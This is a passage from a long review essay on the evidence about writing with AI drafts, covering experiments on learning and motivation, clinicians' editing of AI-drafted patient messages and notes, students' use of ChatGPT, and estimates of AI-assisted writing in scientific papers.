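An AI version that states a view more strongly could be more accurate than the original, since someone who writes poorly may hold a firm view that her own paragraph fails to convey. But writers generally said they would not want AI to make their views seem more extreme, and this was one of the effects that readers saw. The writers may not have noticed it in their own paragraphs, or they may have accepted it in return for clearer prose.

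Röttger and colleagues tested the first possibility with another 669 writers, warning some of them about such effects both before they edited the AI paragraph and before they chose between the two versions. The warnings didn't reliably change how often people edited or which paragraph they preferred, just as Williams-Ceci's warnings hadn't kept people's opinions from shifting. Telling the model to preserve the writer's position did not significantly reduce the exaggeration. Using a system trained on readers' ratings to choose among several AI paragraphs did reduce it, but writers were less willing to accept the chosen paragraph.

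## Tests of what writers can do later without the tool

An AI draft may also affect how a person handles the next text they have to write alone. Critics of AI writing tools often claim together that people learn less about their subject, get worse at writing unaided, and come to want the tool. Any of these could be true without the others. A nurse who asks a model for a report on a new drug may learn a lot about the drug by reading it, get no better at writing reports, and dread writing the next one herself.

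### Learning about the subject

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, tested the first claim on 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College. The students had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing, which most of them knew little about, and to write an analytical essay, such as one on which of three obstacles to carbon capture matters most. They were randomly assigned to a room where proctors allowed AI, with a ChatGPT account already open, or to one where proctors forbade it. Everyone then took a short test without aids. About a week later, 204 students returned to take a second test and write an essay on a related question, both without aids. Nobody had told them to expect more tests.

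Students who studied without AI answered 56% of the questions correctly on the first test, and access to AI while studying added 6.7 percentage points. A week later, the students without AI had dropped to 50%, and those who had been allowed to use it were still 5.1 points ahead. Both differences are statistically significant. Some of the first gain may have come from cheating, because students who had been allowed AI while studying were 12.6 percentage points more likely to break the rules during the test. Contractor and Reyes estimate that cheating explains at most about a third of that gain.

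The evidence that students with access to AI wrote better is much weaker than the evidence that they knew more. A language model and people with postgraduate degrees graded the essays out of 10. Essays by students with access to AI scored only 0.25 points higher overall than the others, which could easily be chance. A week later, when everyone wrote unaided, the students who had previously had AI scored 0.41 points higher for style and clarity, and also for relevance to the question. Their gains in accuracy, evidence and organisation were not significant, nor was their gain in overall quality. With a strict correction for testing five aspects of quality, none of the five aspects would show a significant gain.

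Students with access to AI worked for about as long as those without it, but spent less of that time writing and more of it reading and searching. They most often asked ChatGPT to explain something. Contractor and Reyes used a model to sort these students, based on their chat logs, into those who had mostly worked with the AI and those who had mostly let it do the work, usually by drafting the essay. The table shows how far ahead of the students without AI each group was, in standard deviations.

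| Group | First test | Test a week later | First essay | Unaided essay a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone allowed AI | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Worked with the AI | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Let the AI do the work | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.54 | 0.02 |

The students who let ChatGPT do the work handed in much better essays at first, but a week later their essays were no better than those of students who had never had it. Their later essays were also no worse, though they should have been if people learn less when they use ChatGPT this way. The comparison is fragile because the group had only about two dozen students, they chose to use ChatGPT this way, and none of the results from a week later is statistically significant for either group of ChatGPT users.

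The laboratory also removed one of the main reasons people use AI, which is to finish sooner. Students had to stay for most of the hour, so they could spend the time they saved on drafting on reading, whereas at home they could simply stop. *PAUSE* (2026), which describes a self-reflection tool for AI users, cites an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with tutoring software over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on the kinds of problem it could solve for them, and they later did worse on supervised tests of what they had retained. This suggests what may happen when students control their own time, although the data don't concern writing. Contractor and Reyes cite a field study by Strömberg and colleagues in which AI raised homework scores and lowered exam scores. The losses were concentrated among students whose high marks and unusually short working times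 suggested that they had used AI to do the homework.

Controlled experiments also have mixed results. *ChatGPT acts as a “cognitive crutch” that weakens memory, new research suggests* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment in which students who studied new material with AI tended to remember less of it weeks later. Contractor and Reyes combined 13 other randomised experiments, most of them outside writing, and found that access to AI raised scores on later unaided tests by an average of 0.18 standard deviations. The losses often came from settings where AI could do the practice for the learner. In one, high-school students with plain GPT-4 solved more practice problems in mathematics but scored 0.19 standard deviations lower on the exam. There is more support for the claim that people learn less when AI replaces the studying than for the general claim that they learn less with AI, which does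 not fit these results.

### Practising with AI

*Coach not crutch* (Lira, 2025) tested writing skill using cover letters for job applications. In the first of its three writing experiments, 2,238 people read a short lesson on professional writing, with principles such as "less is more" and "make reading easy". Some then practised by rewriting a bad letter with an AI tool that applied those principles instantly. Others rewrote it alone, and a third group skipped the practice. Everyone then rewrote a new letter without AI, and 87% returned the next day to rewrite another.

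During practice, people using the AI tool wrote letters that were a standard deviation better than those of people working alone. When both groups then wrote unaided, the AI group still led, but by only 0.38 standard deviations, and by 0.41 a day later. They had typed only about a quarter as much during practice and reported less effort. Lira had asked 150 other people to predict the result, and nearly two-thirds expected people to learn more by practising alone.

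Practising alone was a weak comparison, though. People spent about four minutes on it, and a day later they wrote no better than those who had skipped it. The scoring may also have favoured the AI group, because GPT-4o rated the letters on the same principles that the tool had applied. The difference was smaller when human judges chose which of two letters was more likely to win an interview. They chose the AI group's letters 54% of the time, compared with 50% for people who had practised alone. In another of the experiments, people who practised with AI scored higher than people who received feedback from professional editors, but the judges liked the two groups' letters equally.

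In the last experiment, with 2,003 people, one group looked at a letter that AI had rewritten, which they couldn't edit, instead of practising. This took over two minutes less than practising with the tool, but their later letters were as good as those of people who had practised with it. In a follow-up with several hundred participants, this was still true the next day. The benefit of practising with AI seems to have come from seeing a good letter, with editing adding little or nothing.

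An example can teach this task because most of what makes a cover letter good is visible. Readers can see the short sentences and bold type and use both in their next letter, whatever the job. Lira compares this to worked examples in mathematics, which show a solution step by step and teach better than explanations alone.

A finished argument shows much less of the thinking that went into it. Lira's participants started from letters that already had their content, so they had no position to work out. Someone who reads a good AI essay on whether children should choose their school subjects can see that it answers an objection, and she may remember to answer one next time. But she won't learn from it how to find the objection that matters most on a different question, or when an objection should change her mind. If writing is partly a way of working out what one thinks, reading an example gives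 her the result of that work without the practice of doing it.

Lira suggests that examples may help less in fields where an answer doesn't reveal the method behind it, such as mathematics and programming. Consistent with this, people in a later experiment who had solved fraction problems with a GPT-powered assistant struggled with them once the researchers took it away (Cramer, 2026, *Cognitive scientists found using AI for just 10 minutes impairs brain performance*). The Middlebury students who let ChatGPT draft their essays had also seen an example essay on the same subject, and a week later it had not measurably improved their writing, though they may have barely read it.

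Lira's participants had a good reason to read the tool's output, because they knew they would later be tested without AI and could earn money for doing well. Of those who practised with the tool, 95% changed at least something in its output. An employee who needs a letter by noon has no such test to prepare for. Lira expects time pressure and competing incentives to reduce the benefit of practising with the tool, and notes that participants used it only once.

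### *Your Brain on ChatGPT*

In an early study of the effects of repeated use, *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) had 54 people write essays in three sessions while scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity (electroencephalography, or EEG). One group of 18 used ChatGPT, another used a search engine and the third used no tools. In a fourth session, 18 of the participants returned. Those who had used ChatGPT wrote without it, and those who had written without tools could use it. The four sessions took place over four months.

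In the first three sessions, the ChatGPT users showed the weakest connectivity, a measure of how closely the signals at different electrodes are related. They also felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble quoting from them accurately. In the fourth session, the former ChatGPT users showed reduced connectivity in two frequency bands, which Kosmyna and colleagues interpret as under-engagement. They call the possible harm from relying on AI "cognitive debt", a phrase that spread well beyond the research.

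Only the fourth session bears on what people can do after the tool is gone, and it is the weakest part of the study. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculate in a published critique, *Comment on*, that a study of this design would need about 159 participants to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. The fourth session had 18, and they wrote on prompts they had seen before. No group kept its original tool, so familiarity with the prompts could account for some of the changes. The study also contradicts itself on recall. In its results section, the former ChatGPT users quoted their essays more accurately than the people who had just gained ChatGPT, but its discussion reports the reverse.

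The recall result from the earlier sessions is less surprising than it sounds, because people will probably find it harder to quote a sentence they didn't write, though they may still understand the argument it belongs to. Kosmyna and colleagues asked participants about their arguments, which would have been a better test, but didn't report the answers. People who used a search engine quoted their essays about as well as those who used no tools, which suggests that recall doesn't decline steadily as outside help increases.

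The brain recordings are a reasonable start for research on how people write with AI, but they leave open whether months of using it make anyone a worse writer. Stanković and colleagues find no strong evidence that using ChatGPT harmed performance itself. They point out that lower connectivity can reflect a change of strategy or lower motivation, and that Kosmyna's team ran up to 1,000 statistical analyses without explaining clearly how it corrected for them. In the *FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT"*, Kosmyna's team asks people not to use words such as "dumb" or "harm" about the findings, but the paper's abstract is more strongly worded, saying that ChatGPT users "consistently underperformed at neural, linguistic, and behavioral levels."

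### Motivation and confidence after AI help

The third claim, that people come to want the tool, could be true even if they lose no knowledge or skill. A writer who is as capable as ever may still find it tedious to write without the tool.

*Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports four online experiments in which 3,562 people did office tasks such as drafting an email or writing a performance review. Some participants used ChatGPT for the first task and did the second without it, while others did both alone. Fortune (2025) reports that after people switched to working alone, their intrinsic motivation (interest in the work for its own sake) fell by 11% and their boredom rose by 20%.

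Dataconomy (2025) reports that people who used ChatGPT produced better work with it, but on the second task, without it, they did no better than the others and sometimes slightly worse. This contradicts Lira's result less than it seems to, because Lira's participants were practising for a test of the same skill, right after a lesson on it.

Boredom is also only indirect evidence of dependence. Someone bored by writing an email may want the chatbot back, or may just want to write fewer emails. Dataconomy also reports that people felt more in control after the switch, which would be odd if they had come to depend on the tool. The way people use AI matters too. In Lee's experiment, people who had written their own draft first mostly avoided the later drop in satisfaction.

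Li and colleagues measured people's desire for the tool more directly, by how much pay they would forgo for an AI draft. But they measured this only once, so we can't tell whether using AI had raised the amount. The link between experience and adoption in the experiments with complete drafts has the same problem. At Middlebury, too, frequent past use was the best predictor of who would use ChatGPT when allowed. Use may have created a habit, or frequent users may have liked the tool from the start. Students did have some reason to like it, since those with access to AI rated the learning session 13% more enjoyable.

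Loss of confidence could also lead to dependence, because a writer who doubts her own text has more reason to ask the tool for a replacement. In the 2026 survey of 1,923 working adults that linked questioning a chatbot with greater ownership, people who edited its output lightly also tended to be less confident. Light editing may have lowered their confidence by giving them less practice in judging and correcting a text. But people who were already unsure of themselves may have edited lightly because they expected to make the text worse. Something else, such as an unfamiliar subject or a tight deadline, may also have caused both. Any of these would produce the same correlation in a survey that questions people once.

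According to AfroTech, the survey sought people who already used AI in their daily work and recruited them through LinkedIn, professional networks, online forums and direct invitations, so its results also provide little evidence of how confident similar people would be if they had never used AI.

The experiments show that AI can lower confidence, at least briefly, but doesn't always. People who copied AI responses in Lee's study lost some confidence in working alone. Lira's participants, who were free to edit, rated their writing skill about the same whether they had practised with AI, practised alone or skipped the practice. They didn't become overconfident either. Those who practised with AI learned more than the others but didn't report learning more.

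These experiments all lasted one sitting or a few days, and a habit of relying on AI would presumably take longer to form. Few studies have followed writers for months. Kosmyna and colleagues came closest, but they saw each person only three or four times, and most participants did not return for the last session. *A Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) identifies a large gap in long-term research, particularly on adults and professionals. A theoretical review described by Dolan (2026), in *Is AI making us stupid through cognitive offloading?*, suggests that handing mental work to AI can erode specific learned skills, while basic abilities are likely to hold up better. Writing an argument is a learned skill, so it would be among those at risk, but a theoretical review can't show how quickly it might decline or whether practice would restore it.

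Repeated surveys cover longer periods but don't necessarily follow the same people. *Evolution of University Students’ AI Dependency and Creativity* surveyed students in China in four waves, with a new sample each time. This design can show whether students as a group became more dependent on AI as it spread, but not whether those who used it most in the first wave later found it hardest to do without.

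## Records of real use by clinicians, students and chatbot users

Most of the experiments so far used short texts that nobody needed. Doctors' replies to patients provide better evidence of how people treat AI drafts in their normal work, where a wrong reply can injure somebody. Patients can often message their clinic through a website or app called a patient portal, and in some hospitals a model drafts an answer before the doctor opens the message. The records software keeps the draft and the reply the doctor sent, often with the time of each click. Other doctors can judge whether the reply is right.

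### Errors that doctors left in

In a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, Biro and colleagues tested whether doctors would catch errors planted in AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 drafts, four of which contained errors. One misspelt a drug's name, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccines, and a third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

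On average, the physicians missed two-thirds of the errors, and only one corrected all four. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that between 35% and 45% sent each faulty draft without edits. Since about two-thirds left the error in, roughly a quarter must have edited the draft and still missed it. We therefore can't tell from a logged edit whether a doctor checked the draft.

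Afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% considered the drafts safe to use. A physician who hasn't noticed an error has no reason to lower her trust. The other 14 drafts had no such errors, and Biro and colleagues suggest that this made the physicians less vigilant, which is consistent with research on automation bias.

All the physicians worked from drafts, so the simulation can't show how many of these mistakes they would have made without them. A physician who hadn't kept up with the vaccine guidance might have given the old advice anyway, but would be very unlikely to have misspelt the drug in the same way.

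In *The effect of using a large language model to respond* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024), six cancer specialists in Boston first answered invented patient messages as they normally would, then edited GPT-4 drafts until they were fit to send. Their own replies averaged 34 words, the GPT-4 drafts 169, and the edited drafts 160.

Two other doctors recorded which of ten kinds of content each reply contained, such as an instruction to come in or advice on managing symptoms at home. The edited replies did not differ significantly from the drafts in content, but they differed greatly from the replies the doctors had written alone. Compared with the replies written alone, the drafts were more likely to educate the patient and explain what to do if things got worse, and less likely to tell the patient to come in or say what the doctor would do next.

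The doctors also agreed with one another much more when they had drafts. Chen and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

The agreement score is 0 when two people agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. It averaged 0.10 for the doctors' own replies and 0.52 for the assisted ones. Chen and colleagues conclude that the doctors may have adopted the model's assessment of the patient as well as its wording.

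Some of this may have been sensible. A busy doctor may leave out useful advice only because it takes time to type, and greater agreement could mean that the drafts reminded everyone of the same useful points. Leaving out instructions to come in is harder to defend. In 11 of 156 ratings, or 7.1%, the doctors judged that a draft could cause severe harm if they sent it unedited, and in one more that it could cause death. Most of these drafts misjudged how urgent the problem was. But the doctors considered 58% of the drafts acceptable without editing, according to Mass General Brigham, the hospital group where several of the researchers work.

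### What happens in working hospitals

Clinicians in hospitals ignore most of the AI drafts they get. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies, seven of them in live records systems. Average use was at most 20% in the pilots that reported it, and "use" generally meant only that the clinician clicked a button to start from the draft.

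*Prompt engineering with a large language model to assist providers* describes one of those pilots, in which 27 clinicians used 17.5% of 7,605 drafts. Use rose to 35.8% when nurses joined. Hu and colleagues report that clinicians in this pilot used 2.6% of the drafts with little or no editing.

A draft can go unused because the message never got a reply, rather than because a clinician read the draft and rejected it. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health workers in New York. Their system drafted an answer to every message, but 80% of the messages never got a reply. The overall rate of use was 19.4%, and it rose from 12% to 20% after the hospital improved its instructions to the model. Rates from different hospitals are hard to compare unless unanswered messages are counted the same way in each.

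Clinicians at a Dutch university hospital used AI drafts much more. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025) analysed 919 replies by 100 clinicians, who could start each reply from a GPT-4 draft or a blank page. The clinicians chose the draft 58% of the time. They kept more than a tenth of it in 43% of those cases, or about a quarter of all replies.

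Clinicians who kept more than a tenth of a draft usually kept far more, with a median word overlap of 86% between draft and reply. Replies below that threshold still had a median word overlap of 58%, compared with 16% for replies that started blank, so some drafts counted as discarded probably contributed a good deal to the reply.

The drafts did not save the Dutch clinicians significant time. Those who kept more than a tenth of the draft spent less time writing than those who started from scratch (a median of 74 seconds against 88), but they took longer to begin (53 seconds against 34). Use also varied between departments, with neurologists starting from the draft 95% of the time and cancer specialists 21%, although the model had the same instructions for both.

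In one published example, a doctor revised the substance of an AI-drafted message to a patient. The model had written that norovirus can stay in the stool for up to three weeks and suggested sending a sample after that. The doctor recommended waiting four weeks, named the test, explained what further tests might follow if the result was high, and added some sympathy and a "Get well soon!"

Doctors in San Diego sometimes kept the pleasantries in an AI draft but replaced its medical advice. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) describes a reply to a patient with a sore elbow. The draft said that an X-ray or physical therapy might be necessary. The doctor kept its opening sentence about the patient's knee, but wrote that an X-ray was unlikely to show much without a recent injury and that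 an examination should come first. In another reply, the doctor kept the good wishes for a trip to Thailand but questioned the dose of a drug that the draft had offered to prescribe.

Researchers chose these few examples, so they can't show how often doctors revise this carefully. Tai-Seale and colleagues also measured 10,679 replies. They randomly assigned 52 volunteers to get the drafts immediately or three weeks later, while another 70 doctors never got them. Access to drafts raised reading time by about 22% and reply length by 18%, but didn't significantly change writing time. Neither the San Diego study nor the Dutch one counted errors in the messages patients received.

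### Why doctors discard drafts and still miss errors

Doctors could both reject most drafts and miss two-thirds of the errors in them if the two findings describe different drafts. A doctor can see at a glance that a draft is too long, answers the wrong question or recommends yet another appointment, and she starts again. If the draft looks right, she keeps it and may have little reason to look for mistakes. Low use would then show that doctors are good at noticing poor drafts, but not that they check the ones they keep.

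The doctors in Chen's study had to edit the draft, while those in working hospitals could ignore it. Doctors may also be more careful with real patients than with invented ones.

Even so, doctors who edit a draft don't seem to turn it into what they would have written alone. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, estimated how much editing that would take. They compared models' drafts with replies that clinicians had written independently, looking for matching content sentence by sentence. Precision is the share of the draft that the clinician's reply also contains, and recall is the share of the clinician's reply that the draft contains. The two combine into one score:

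score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

One test compared paid clinicians' replies to 300 real patient messages with drafts from three models small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers. With minimal instructions, the models had an average precision of 0.07 and an average recall of 0.26, meaning that a clinician would have had to delete about 93% of a draft and write about three-quarters of her reply herself. Training the models on 144,000 earlier conversations raised the average score only from 0.10 to 0.14. The drafts were better at covering the same general themes, scoring 0.58, but poor at asking patients for more information.

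Chen's doctors, by contrast, cut an average of only nine words from their drafts. The studies used different models and patients, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the gap is very large. It suggests that doctors who see a draft consider whether it is good enough instead of what they would have written themselves. This may be reasonable, because there is rarely a single correct reply. Chen's doctors barely agreed with one another when they wrote alone, so a colleague's reply might also have scored badly if used as a draft.

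If doctors reject drafts mainly because they look poor, they will keep more drafts as models improve. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated drafts for 51 messages without knowing which system had written them. Drafts from Epic, the records software used in most of these hospitals, averaged 2.95 out of 5 for quality. Drafts from the hospital's own systems, which ran on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 4.27 and 4.39, and the clinicians expected them to need much less editing. The ratings don't establish that the higher-rated drafts were safer.

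As a rough calculation, suppose a model writes 1,000 drafts and 7% contain a dangerous error, about the rate Chen's doctors reported. If doctors use a fifth of the drafts and miss two-thirds of the errors in them, about nine dangerous replies go out. If they use three-fifths and nothing else changes, 28 go out. The rates come from different studies, and doctors may discard dangerous drafts more often than this assumes. Better models should also make fewer mistakes, but at the higher rate of use they would have to cut the error rate by two-thirds to keep the number of dangerous replies at about nine.

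### Notes on visits the doctor attended

Hospitals also use "ambient" AI, which listens to a visit and drafts the doctor's note. The doctor is in a much better position to check this note than a drafted reply to a message, because she took part in the conversation. She has usually asked her questions and decided on a treatment before she reads the note, whereas she may see a drafted reply before she has thought about the problem.

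Clinicians' edits to AI-drafted notes often concern medical facts. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, classified 713 edited passages from 200 visits at the University of California, Irvine. Of these passages, 40% involved tests, procedures and orders, 30% symptoms, 27% medication and 26% diagnoses. Only about 12% involved changes in terminology and 7% changes in style. In one example, "Keppra one pump BID" (twice a day) became "Keppra 500 mg BID". These edits are much closer to critical revision than the superficial editing in Noy and Zhang's experiment, but the sample contained only notes that clinicians had edited.

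Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, also included unedited notes. In a pilot with 31 doctors at another Californian hospital, the software's vendor could supply editing figures for 960 notes. Doctors changed 9% of the words in the median note and left 14.9% of the notes unchanged. They also rated 356 drafts and found that 5.3% contained an error that could cause serious harm if left uncorrected. If such errors were equally common among the unedited notes, about 1 in 19 of those notes would have contained one. The errors may well have been rarer there, since doctors had less reason to change a good note. Taylor and colleagues did not check which errors remained in the final notes.

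Individual doctors' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% of words changed. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (Cho, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found a similar spread in 71,173 sections of notes from Irvine. It grouped 207 clinicians by how much they changed the everyday health terms in the drafts. Most (175) made moderate changes, 28 made very heavy ones, and four left these terms unchanged in every section. A hospital that looked only at its average would miss those four. The groups did not differ significantly by medical specialty, so personal habit may matter more than the type of work.

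Some edits make a note less certain. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) found that when clinicians replaced part of a draft, they added hedging words more often than they removed them. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 clinicians about such changes in *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*. One complained of saying "possibly this" during a visit and the AI writing it "as if it's definitive." The writers in Röttger's experiment, by contrast, mostly accepted AI paragraphs that made them seem more confident. Clinicians have more reason to object, since false certainty can mislead the next doctor. They also hedge for legal reasons. One had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus" to protect themselves in case the diagnosis changed.

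Missing information is probably harder to catch than a wrong dose. The doctors in Taylor's study found accidental omissions in 18% of the drafts they rated, more than any other type of error. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical notes, notes that the reader has to recognise what is absent. It also cites evidence that human checking cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, so checking can work very well when the reader has something to check against.

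### Students who had permission

Students' essays and chat logs are a similar record, though students can usually choose whether to share them. In *Generative AI Use in College Writing Classes*, Madsen Hardy, Fassihi and colleagues (2026) studied writing courses at Boston University that were set up to experiment with AI. Instructors gave students ChatGPT Plus, taught them how to use it responsibly, and let them submit papers containing up to 50% AI text. Students had to mark in blue any AI text they copied word for word.

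College students who were allowed to use AI copied far less from it than the rules permitted. Petrova (2026) reports in *Given permission to use AI, most college students show surprising restraint* that only 8.2% of the words in 50 papers were in blue, which marked text copied from AI. More than half of the students had no blue text. Those who copied mostly worked short phrases into their own sentences, and whole paragraphs made up only about 6% of the blue text.

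The chat logs, from 34 of the students, contained 290 requests. Only 18.6% were for ChatGPT to write text, while about a quarter were for help with revision. Requests for text usually came in the last quarter of a conversation, after the student had asked about planning and sources. Jo and Raghavan's story writers, who nearly all asked for a complete draft, had only minutes to write and no course to learn from. The Boston students had a semester, met regularly with an instructor and were graded.

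The students who took part were probably more careful than average. All 50 volunteered their papers after the semester ended, and a student who had struggled or secretly pasted in an essay had good reason not to. The students also marked the AI text themselves. Instructors had seen earlier drafts, which should have discouraged outright lying, but a student could still forget a sentence or not count a reworded one as AI text. The 8.2% also doesn't include arguments that students took from ChatGPT and reworded.

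About a quarter of the participants were studying English as a foreign language. These students included fewer AI passages than native speakers did. They asked for help with revision about twice as often, but rarely asked ChatGPT to explain a reading. There were roughly a dozen of them, so this is at most a reason to doubt that weaker English always leads to more copying.

In a smaller pilot at Kennesaw State University, 20 undergraduates recorded their screens and described their thinking during a 20-minute writing session. Its lead researcher explains in Stuff that these students also rarely accepted AI text without changing it. The researchers left the room so the students would feel less observed, but the students knew someone would watch the recording.

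Students showed much less restraint in *Student Evaluation of Repeated AI Feedback Across a Semester of Writing* (2026), in which they wrote regular reflective essays and then asked an AI tool for feedback. The course encouraged them to write the essays unaided, but the AI detector Pangram classified 8.5% of the essays as likely AI-generated in the first assignment and 40.3% in the thirteenth. The researchers used the detector only to describe the class as a whole, and they advise against using it to judge individual students. Some of the rise could reflect false positives or students absorbing the style of the feedback, but a nearly fivefold increase is hard to explain unless more students were using AI to write.

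The two courses differed in many ways, so we can't tell which difference mattered most. Repetition is one plausible reason, since a student who enjoys working out an essay in September may have less patience for the thirteenth reflection in December. The Boston students were also writing research papers, and an instructor followed their drafts, so they had more reason to do the thinking themselves and would have found it harder to hide if they hadn't.

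### What people ask chatbots to do

Records from chatbot companies cover far more people, but in less detail. Economists working with OpenAI classified a large sample of ChatGPT messages for *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025). Writing accounted for about 40% of work-related messages in June 2025. In about two-thirds of all writing messages, users asked ChatGPT to change text they had supplied, for example by editing, criticising or translating it, and in the rest they asked for new text.

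This suggests that asking for a complete draft, the focus of most of the experiments, may not be the most common way people write with a chatbot. However, the figures count messages rather than documents, so five requests to polish one email count for more than a single request that produces a whole report. Users may also be supplying text that another chatbot wrote.

A chatbot asked to edit a text can also add new ideas. In one of the writing sessions recorded by Jelson and colleagues, a student had developed the essay's initial ideas and structure without ChatGPT. ChatGPT then introduced new content, which the student put directly into the final essay.

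## Evidence from scientific papers and peer reviews

Scientific papers form a far larger record than clinic messages or student essays, and they are dated, so researchers can compare writing from before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. But papers are published without any AI drafts or chats that went into them, and few authors disclose using a model, so researchers have to infer AI use from the finished text.

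### Words that became common too quickly

Language models overuse certain words. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) searched 15.1 million biomedical abstracts for words that were more common in 2024 than the trend from 2021 and 2022 predicted. "Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected. The share of abstracts containing "potential", which was already common, was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected. Nearly all the 2024 words were matters of style, such as "underscores", which a new disease would not explain, whereas the words that spread suddenly during the pandemic were nearly all about its subject matter, such as "remdesivir". From the excess words, Kobak and colleagues estimated that authors had used a language model on at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts.

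Two of the same researchers have since refined the method. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, illustrate it with the word "these". In December 2025, 50% of the biomedical abstracts in their collection contained the word, compared with the 33% expected from the 2018 to 2022 trend. A model presumably added the word to the extra 17% of abstracts. This figure undercounts AI use, because people also use models on abstracts that would have contained "these" anyway.

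Let *q* be the observed share of abstracts with the word, *h* the share expected without models, *m* the share among abstracts that a model helped to write, and β the proportion of such abstracts. Then

q = (1 − β) × h + β × m, which gives β = (q − h) / (m − h).

Nobody can observe *m*, but it can't be more than 1. Setting it to 1 gives the smallest possible β, which is (0.50 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or about 0.25. At least a quarter of the abstracts therefore had help from a model.

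A single word can't give a much better estimate, because many AI-assisted abstracts don't contain it. Holzwarth and colleagues therefore count the papers that contain at least one word from a large set. With enough words, nearly every assisted paper contains one, so *m* approaches 1 and the minimum estimate approaches the true figure. By this method, 77% of full biomedical papers from 2025 showed signs of AI help, rising to 89% in December.

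The estimate depends on *h*, how common these words would have been in 2025 without language models, which nobody can check. Scientists may have picked up some of the words by reading AI text, which would make the estimate too high, or started avoiding the notorious ones, which would make it too low.

### Mixture estimates and trained detectors

A mixture estimate gets *m* by having a model write or rewrite papers and measuring which words it uses. Researchers then find the mix of human and AI text that best matches new papers. Liang and colleagues (2025) did this for 1,121,912 papers posted or published up to September 2024, and the work is also a chapter of *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025). AI use was highest and grew fastest in computer science, and was lower in mathematics and the Nature journals.

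The weakness of this approach is that scientists may not use the same model or the same prompts as the researchers. In the example of "these", β would be 63% if *m* were 0.6 and 30% if it were 0.9. Holzwarth and colleagues point to two mixture studies of computer science abstracts from early 2024, whose estimates were 35% and 18%.

Saad and Ting (2026), in *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance*, instead used real examples of AI-assisted writing from 392 astronomy papers whose authors said they had used a model. They estimate that 54% of astronomy papers from 2025 carry traces of model use, while only 0.81% disclose it. The statistical margin is ±8 percentage points, but other reasonable assumptions about *h* would add as much as 26 points. The excess of words that signal model use also more than halved between 2023 and 2026 as authors learned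 to avoid them, so a method that ignored this change could show a decline in use when authors had only become better at concealing it.

A trained detector is a program that has learned from examples to tell human text from AI text. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) used one on 7,251 medical articles published since January 2022 and found AI-generated text in 2.7% of them. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) used both a detector and a mixture estimate on computer science papers, with similar results.

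| Papers | Period | Method | Estimated AI share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical, full text | December 2025 | Excess words | 89% | Holzwarth and colleagues |
| Biomedical, abstracts | December 2025 | Excess words | 68% | Holzwarth and colleagues |
| Astronomy, full text | 2025 | Mixture | 54% | Saad and Ting |
| Computer science, literature reviews | 2023–2025 | Mixture; detector | 21.4%; 20.0% | *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* |
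| Computer science, other papers | 2023–2025 | Mixture; detector | 14.0%; 11.4% | *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* |
| Medical articles | From January 2022 | Detector | 2.7% | *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* |

The 2.7% figure is lower than the 89% partly because it includes articles from before ChatGPT. The methods also count different things. Analysis of excess words can detect that a model changed any part of a paper, whereas the medical study counted an article only if the detector classed more than a tenth of it as AI-generated.

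A test at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, suggests that detectors mostly miss light editing. The organisers of its 2026 track for position papers, which argue for a point of view, gave ten passages to GPT-5.5 with various instructions and ran the detector Pangram on the results. Pangram did not flag passages the model had only proofread or copy-edited, but it did flag those the model had written from a one-sentence plan. Detector figures are therefore closer to a count of AI drafts, while excess-word figures are closer to a count of any AI use. We would expect a large gap between the two if most scientists used models mainly for editing.

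That may be changing quickly. In another NeurIPS track, for datasets and evaluations, Pangram flagged at least half of the text in 5.6% of sampled submissions in 2025 and 43.7% in 2026.

### Polished or unread

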